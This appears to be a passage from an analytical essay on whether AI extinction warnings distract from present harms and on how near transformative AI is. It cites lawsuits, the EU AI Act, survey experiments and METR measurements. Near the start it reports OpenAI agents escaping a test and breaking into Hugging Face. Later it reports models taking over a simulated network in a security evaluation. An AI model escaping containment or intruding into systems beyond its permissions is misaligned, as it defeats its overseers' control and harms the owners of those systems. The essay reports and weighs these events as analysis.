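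Ball describes another kind of distraction, which doesn't depend on how much coverage a story gets. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, many journalists reported that the AI had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the test ran without the usual safeguards against hacking and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. A story about a rebellious machine can make people overlook the company's carelessness. But the Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

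### AlgorithmWatch on tobacco and the EU's AI Act

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that such distraction has already weakened a law. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, begins with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research rather than attack the findings directly. This gave governments a reason to wait, and other industries copied the tactic.

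Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives are using a new method when they talk about how their products might one day wipe out civilisation. In his view, this makes today's harms look small and suggests that only the makers can control the technology. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors.

The tobacco comparison shows how unusual this strategy would be, but not whether it works. Doubt helped cigarette companies because legislators who are unsure of a danger tend to put off acting. A legislator who believes that a product could kill everyone has a reason to act at once, and might pass stricter rules than the company had in mind.

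Kayser-Bril's evidence that it did work comes from the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers were negotiating in 2023. Official lists of AI's risks, such as one the European Commission drew up in 2021, had not included the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. Kayser-Bril writes that seconds later she praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed, and that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

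The speech supports only part of this. Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*, did quote the statement and mention the voluntary rules. But between the two she praised the AI Act and urged lawmakers to adopt it "as soon as possible". She wanted companies in Europe to commit voluntarily to its principles until it came into force.

Lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024, and in several places it was tougher on present harms than the Commission's 2021 draft. The final Act banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, whereas the draft only required companies to notify people about it. The Act also banned building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. Lawmakers did weaken the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, by letting companies argue that a system on the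 official list wasn't high-risk. But national governments had already asked for a similar exemption in December 2022, before the warnings that Kayser-Bril blames.

The real watering down came more than two years after the speech. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It took effect on July 27, 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption. The high-risk rules had been due to apply from August 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, they will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into products.

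The EU's package fits Kayser-Bril's theory rather well in one respect. It delayed rules about discrimination in hiring but, as Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement* points out, left the main duties of companies that make general-purpose models unchanged. Those duties include the Act's provisions on catastrophic risk, which cover disasters that may never happen.

A more ordinary explanation is that the duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025, while the high-risk rules depended on unfinished technical standards. The Commission was also cutting regulation in many other areas. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts ten such packages since February 2025, in areas including farming, chemicals and cars, where fear of superintelligence can hardly explain the cuts. The AI package also added protection against one present harm. After a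 scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, it banned AI that "undresses" people in photographs without their consent, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from what critics have said in the press. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is hardly neutral, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

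- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves
- it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from real harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

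They accept that investment has risen, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings caused this, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the alarm followed. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. That is possible, but investors seldom fund studies of biased software.

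Executives are prominent in AI policy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives have long been prominent in other industries too, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. On this view, executives' influence comes from money and power, and they would have it even if no one mentioned extinction.

The reply to the third effect is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as evidence that companies do discuss present harms. Pichai called historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But the pictures had already embarrassed Google publicly, so he could hardly have ignored them. Swoboda and colleagues also mention a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from warning regulators about safety. But a company could silence its employees about today's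 products while its chief executive talked freely about the distant future.

The arguments that warnings about extinction don't distract from present harms are more persuasive about politicians. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI, but signed bills on deepfakes. If concern about extinction had taken over the state's legislative agenda, one would expect him to have done the opposite. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

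Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and worry about extinction can lead people to look at other risks too. They concede that there may be some distraction. For example, someone concerned about discrimination might spend money on removing prejudice and abuse from a model's training data, which someone concerned about extinction might consider a waste.

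Their conclusion that the argument is "largely unsupported" is fair to the evidence they discuss. But a critic needs only one of the four effects to be real. Although Newsom's deepfake laws show that present harms still got attention, nobody knows how much they would have got without the warnings.

### The survey experiments

An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

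One group in each experiment read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

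The table gives the difference between people who read the existential headlines and the control group. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. A few of these would probably look significant by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
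|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

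The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing ordinary harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would do. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

One result favours the critics. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted p-value was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The third study, which was larger, did not replicate this. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the second study's looks unlikely, but a small one is possible.

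Hoes was not trying to defend the warnings; she called the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. She also interprets the result cautiously, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

That caution is sensible, because the experiments could not test the version of the claim that depends on fixed resources. A participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose between hearings on superintelligence and chatbots. The result still matters for legislatures, because politicians who neglect harms that voters care about may lose votes. It doesn't cover lobbying or the limited time of the few legislative staff who understand AI.

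The experiments tell us even less about newsrooms. Hoes and Gilardi chose what each group read, but the critics object to what editors choose to publish. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. A better test of legislatures and newsrooms would compare the hours of hearings or minutes of airtime that each kind of harm received before and after a burst of warnings.

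A UK House of Lords committee judged that fears for human existence were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The immediate risks the committee listed included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation.

### The autumn of 2026

The weeks after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 were a rough test of the claim, because the risk of extinction from AI had never had so much publicity. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by the left-wing news site The Intercept, Lennard (2026) called it a suspicious time for executives to talk about the end of the world. She pointed out that opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She said the subject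 was highly convenient for the executives, but did not claim to know what they believed.

If the warnings were meant to draw attention away from present harms, they failed. On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI; Florida had sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" that the states accused the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. In November, TechSpot reported, 42 attorneys general objected when the bankrupt chatbot company Character.AI wanted to sell its users' conversations.

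Present harms were also an issue in that month's elections. The law firm WilmerHale noted in "The 2026 Midterms and AI" that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres.

None of this shows that the warnings helped. State lawyers usually spend months preparing a case, so they had probably begun work on the October lawsuits before Coxon resigned. There might have been even more lawsuits and campaigning without the warnings. But critics who think the warnings greatly distract from present harms have to explain why those harms and extinction both became more prominent in the same months.

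By then the charge was also coming from the right. David Marcus (2026), in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, a column for Fox News, calls the idea that AI will destroy humanity within a decade absurd and asks how it is going to kill him. The problems he accuses the companies of avoiding include social media addiction, AI bias and Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Courts were still dealing with that law, however. In August a federal appeals court had narrowed it and allowed thousands of lawsuits against social media companies to continue. Masnick and Beadon, in their Techdirt series *Section 230*, treat the ruling as a serious mistake.

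Critics on the left and right disagree about the purpose of the distraction. Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction helps companies escape regulation, while David Marcus complains that Democrats are using it to "regulate industry to death". In *Networks embrace their latest form of panic*, also for Fox, Graham (2026) compares the coverage to earlier alarm about global warming and notes that President Trump calls the fears a "hoax". Kayser-Bril and Marcus could both be right if the warnings produced strict rules for future AI and weak ones for the products people use now. By December 2026, Congress had passed neither kind of rule in response to the warnings.

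Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used the warnings to demand action on everyday harm. In a post on September 17, he mocked AI executives for announcing that the end was near and then asking for an exemption from antitrust law. He proposed making the companies liable for "whatever bad stuff their bots do", which would cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide as well as one that tried to take over the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the post approvingly in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026).

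## Whether transformative AI is near

Hearings on superintelligence look much more like a distraction if superintelligence is fifty years away than if it is two. Critics who call extinction warnings inflated usually assume the longer timeline. Their claim is about what AI can do now and will soon be able to do, so anyone can check it against the record without knowing why people issue the warnings.

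People mean different things when they say that transformative AI is near. Some mean that AI already does very hard tasks well. Others mean that it has begun to speed up AI research, which would bring later advances sooner. A third group expects an economic change as large as the industrial revolution, and only that change is transformative AI in the strict sense. A skeptic who underestimates AI's ability to prove theorems could still be right to doubt that it will soon transform work in offices and factories.

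### Invention and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their category of "normal" technologies includes electricity and the internet, which changed whole economies. They could therefore accept that AI will eventually be transformative, but they disagree with both doomers and accelerationists about how fast this will happen and whether people will stay in control. They also reject the idea, common to hopeful and fearful accounts, that AI is like a separate species that may become superintelligent and act on its own.

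Their argument separates the invention of a technology from its use. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, lists four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start using them, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan gives an example from programming. A large language model is an invention, a code editor that uses it is a product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters.

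The last step can take a generation. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. Productivity rose once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and institutions and regulators slow change. They also think exam scores are a poor guide to economic effect, because a model that passes a law exam may still be unable to do a lawyer's work for clients.

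According to the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. The reply accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

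In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that a normal technology can still have unpredictable effects. AI companions surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had thought imminent, had not materialised.

By mid-2026 AI agents were doing much of the work of programming, which was a harder test for the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compare a programmer's job to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it. AI has compressed the middle layer. They argue that better models alone won't automate the outer layers, and that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches some level of ability.

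Their argument is stronger for jobs so far than for future jobs. Deciding what to build takes judgement, and Narayanan accepts in a later note that AI agents' current weaknesses in judgement and creativity could disappear in the near future. He then relies on a different argument, that people will still have to do any work that nobody can specify clearly enough to hand over to AI.

### The missing steps to catastrophe

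Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly from the history of other technologies. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, looked instead at what AI had done. Writing in November 2025, he divided the argument for extinction into three steps: an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then goals that conflict fatally with people's. He searched the record of 2023 to 2025 for each and found none. No system had kept improving itself without people, and human researchers had thought of every major new design. Loss, a standard measure of how well a model has learned from its training data, had fallen along a smooth curve. Annual spending on research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while models' annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6.

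Some of this evidence was weak even at the time. El Louadi used a standard formula to calculate the loss curve from the growth in computing power, rather than measuring it, so the curve would have been smooth whatever the companies had achieved. The maximum MMLU score is 100, so a model that already scores about 90 can't gain another 16 points.

He fairly observed that AI was not improving itself on its own, but someone who expected self-improvement to begin in 2027 would also have expected none in 2025. El Louadi replies that sixty years without it should make people more skeptical. It should, though for most of that time no computer could write a working program from a plain-English request.

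### Theorems and break-ins

Other skeptics claimed that the technology has permanent limits. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) wrote that all existing AI systems, including large language models, are undoubtedly narrow, meaning they are useful only in the area they were built for. He wrote that a language model recombines word sequences from its source texts and that "nothing else is possible with this technology".

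On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published only a four-page summary because he considered Claude's 250,000-page written draft "slop", according to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026). The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it within a day and that Alpöge said Claude had far outpaced him near the end. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

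VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several other results from the same ten days as the proof, including nearly simultaneous proofs that two important classes of algebraic problems differ in difficulty. Some smaller results came from a 16-year-old who ran her own AI system on a laptop. In October, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had relied on to argue that other problems were hard. VentureBeat adds that people still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies.

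Rehak's claim about what language models can do is out of date. Recombining old texts may be a fair description of how they work, but if recombination can produce a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859, the description tells us little about the models' limits. Rehak's other claim, that the models have no real understanding, has not been refuted, because a correct proof doesn't settle whether its author understood it.

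Newport's doubt is narrower. He writes in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that almost every recent breakthrough has concerned code or mathematics, which have strict rules and huge amounts of training data. This is mostly right. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then let a model try a problem millions of times and reward its successes. They can't train a model this way to give marriage counselling, because a computer can't check whether the advice is good.

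But these are also the subjects an AI would need for AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. They may not work as well there, because a computer can check a proof in minutes or hours, while testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks and a lot of money.

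Hacking is also easy to check, since an attacker either gets in or doesn't. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Even so, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and Claude Mythos Preview had beaten the institute's much easier network only in April.

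Slow adoption gives little protection against attackers. A hospital may need ten years to approve an AI system, but a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital without anyone's approval. So could a model that escaped from its developer, if the people who fear this are right. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this is why they recommend resilience, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but defenders would have to do this quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that in early December the US government and eight companies, among them Apple, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid change to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Thousands of organisations would have to replace important software quickly, and according to the theory of slow adoption, organisations do this badly.

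### AI that speeds up AI research

In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80 percent of the code the company added to its own software, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). That figure doesn't by itself show that an intelligence explosion is starting, because a company can automate most of its code-writing and still have to wait for people to choose experiments or for computers to run them.

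Narayanan distinguishes several steps that people tend to conflate. Delegating a task to AI may not automate it, automating the task may not automate the whole process, and automating the process may not speed up progress. Self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are later steps. He points out that AI already writes nearly all the code for many software teams. These teams release new versions moderately faster, but it is unclear how much their users benefit. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures, and that AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and has similar ideas.

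METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure the effect inside Anthropic, which commissioned the study and gave METR unusual access. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the abilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty.

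Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that this implies a much larger effect on researchers. Suppose half of normal progress comes from more computing power in training and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

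Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on computers for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour when the computers stay the same:

- to find better methods twice as fast, a laboratory needs 2² = 4 times the labour
- to find them three times as fast, it needs 3² = 9 times the labour

Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at twelve. If better AI speeds up the researchers further, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

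The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's model is very simple and the staff were judging their own speed, which people do poorly. When METR timed 16 experienced programmers in early 2025, AI tools made them 19 percent slower, though they thought the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think people now judge their own speed more accurately.

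On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, a pseudonymous writer offers another explanation: Anthropic may have benefited from reinforcement learning, the method of rewarding a model's successes, later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began to use the method heavily. Nobody credited AI agents at the time, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up once. If the explanation is right, Anthropic's speedup was a single gain and there is no reason to expect it to compound. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this account, since three of its four measures of capability began rising faster around the time that reasoning models appeared.

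METR concluded that AI was probably the main reason progress was still fast, but Anthropic had METR's reasons removed from the published report, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details might help competitors. Salvaggio observes that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's argument, though none of this shows that METR is wrong.

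AI therefore does much more of the work of AI research than it did when El Louadi wrote. His narrower claim, that nobody has seen sustained self-improvement without human direction, is still true. Anthropic has published a chart of how far it has automated its own work, and it still shows none at the highest level, Level 5. Narayanan predicts that even automating every task will bring no sudden jump, because people will still link the tasks together. No company has automated every task, so his prediction is untested. He concedes that a fully closed loop, with no people in it, could upset the balance of control, and he thinks such a loop is a better target for regulation than computing power.

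### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provided a more direct test of El Louadi's claim about loss by releasing OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the release would help competitors, but thought that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

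The test text came from OpenAI's own code. A model reads it one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent and the last model gave it 47 percent.

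In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five to six months. He also wrote that OpenAI could conceivably see an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

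So the curve that El Louadi said was smooth has had a sharp break, at least at OpenAI. He might reply that people caused the break, and the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) thinks they did. According to *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That fits what Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that pretraining hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

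There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of test text was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for this, the measurement may understate progress before 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the acceleration, four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

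Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) makes the same point for Anthropic and published the company's own curve. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

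Techkoll also reports that two indexes of what finished models can do, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026 to match the one in loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of output to reason, and that OpenAI's models gained from this in the years when their loss was flat.

The lack of a second break only modestly supports the skeptics, because the existing trend was already steep. METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that among the models of 2025 this time doubled about every three and a half months, a more than tenfold increase per year. As of November 2026, the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving quickly and had become harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities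 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### The economy so far

Nothing comparable has happened to the economy. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. That is less than 0.05% of the world's annual output of more than $110 trillion.

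Two flat months prove little. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic, whose sales rose steeply in the first half of 2026. Revenue also doesn't measure the benefit to people who use AI for free. But if businesses were replacing large parts of their workforce with AI, they would probably be buying much more of it.

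Unreliable answers are one reason for caution. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know, as a share of the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. In November it found that the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 percent. If the model got 60 questions out of 100 right, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40. Although the same model took over the British test network, a hospital might reasonably refuse to let it write discharge notes unchecked.

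Other models invent facts much less often. In October, the firm found rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Skeptics who treat invented facts as an unavoidable flaw of language models have to explain that gap. Developers can evidently make their models much more cautious if they want to.

So far, the skeptics have predicted AI's effect on jobs better than their opponents have. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had hired 55 percent more radiologists since 2016. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records for 2023 and 2024. They found that chatbots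 saved users about 3 percent of their time and had no measurable effect on pay or hours.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that adoption is slow, though most of it concerns older systems. The models that did the most remarkable things in 2026 had been on sale for only weeks or months, or were not on sale at all, so it's too early for them to show up in wage records. Weak figures also wouldn't rule out a great change over the long run. During Britain's industrial revolution, output per person probably grew by less than 1 percent a year for decades, too slowly to stand out over any two years.

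That comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than it supports the people who expect transformation soon. The imminence premise requires AI to do within a few years what steam and machinery did over several generations. People usually argue that it could because AI, unlike steam, might also take over the work of invention and adoption. Firms might need to reorganise less for an AI that could do any remote job than they did for the electric motor, because they could employ the AI as they now employ a person. Nobody has such a system yet, so this exception to the historical pattern is also untested.

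### Forecasts and the people who make them

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that he expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. He uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. On November 25 his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent. Legg has used this phrase for AI that can do the kinds of cognitive work an ordinary person can, which is a much lower bar than Hassabis's test.

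Neither man predicted an industrial revolution by those dates. Mowshowitz went further in *AI #195* (2026). He wrote that superintelligent AI researchers, or AI able to do all remote work, might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, though he added that they might not.

Researchers as a group have expected a longer wait. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same ability, so the gap of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey also predates the reasoning models of 2024, and its dates are now more useful as a record of expert opinion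 at the time than as a forecast.

Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, and a near date for AGI makes it easier to justify Google's spending. *Vibe coding toward the incident horizon* (2026), a satire, jokes that AGI is "always one year away", which lets executives announce it without having to deliver it. That doesn't describe Legg, whose forecast has hardly moved since 2011. Skeptics also have interests at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after their thesis and planned to publish a book on it in 2027. Their stake is much smaller than a share in Google, but changing their minds would still be awkward.

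Track records are more helpful here than motives. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035, nine years too late, though they had no obvious reason to want a late date. Hinton was wrong in the opposite direction about radiologists. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how soon AI would manage difficult intellectual feats, while some of AI's pioneers overestimated how soon it would replace people at work. We would expect both errors if Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate invention from adoption.

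Some of these forecasts are easier to prove wrong than others. By January 2028, anyone will be able to say whether Legg's lower bar has been met, though people will no doubt argue about the definition. Pachocki's suggestion of an avalanche in 2027 will be harder to judge unless OpenAI keeps publishing its losses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades, so a quiet 2027 would be little evidence of whether they are right, but mass unemployment among programmers would show that they were wrong about the outer layers of the sandwich.

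## What the case for a pause needs from the date of transformative AI

Forecasters disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, and pause advocates want governments to act before anyone knows who is right. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, called for a pause in training frontier models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*.

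Hodak could make that objection whether he expected transformative AI in two years or in fifty. Hendrycks's demand is more closely tied to the date, although only parts of the argument for a pause depend on it.

### The argument in five premises

Pause advocates differ over details, but most of them need something like these five premises:

1. AI of this kind is dangerous. The date makes almost no difference to this.
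2. Safeguards against the danger are not ready. This describes the present, so it doesn't depend on the date.
3. The AI may arrive before the safeguards do. This depends directly on the date.
4. A pause would help. This depends partly on the date.
5. The cost of a pause is acceptable. This also depends partly on the date.

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell readers to ask whether anyone could create an AI that stayed friendly after surpassing human intelligence. If nobody can, building an AI smarter than humans would be as deadly in 2060 as in 2027. A distant date weakens the first premise only slightly, because developers may have found safer methods by then.

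The third premise compares the date transformative AI arrives with the date the safeguards are ready, so it doesn't require transformative AI to be near. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 should still accept the premise if the safeguards will take until 2060, and someone who expects it in 2029 could reject the premise if they thought one year's work would make it safe.

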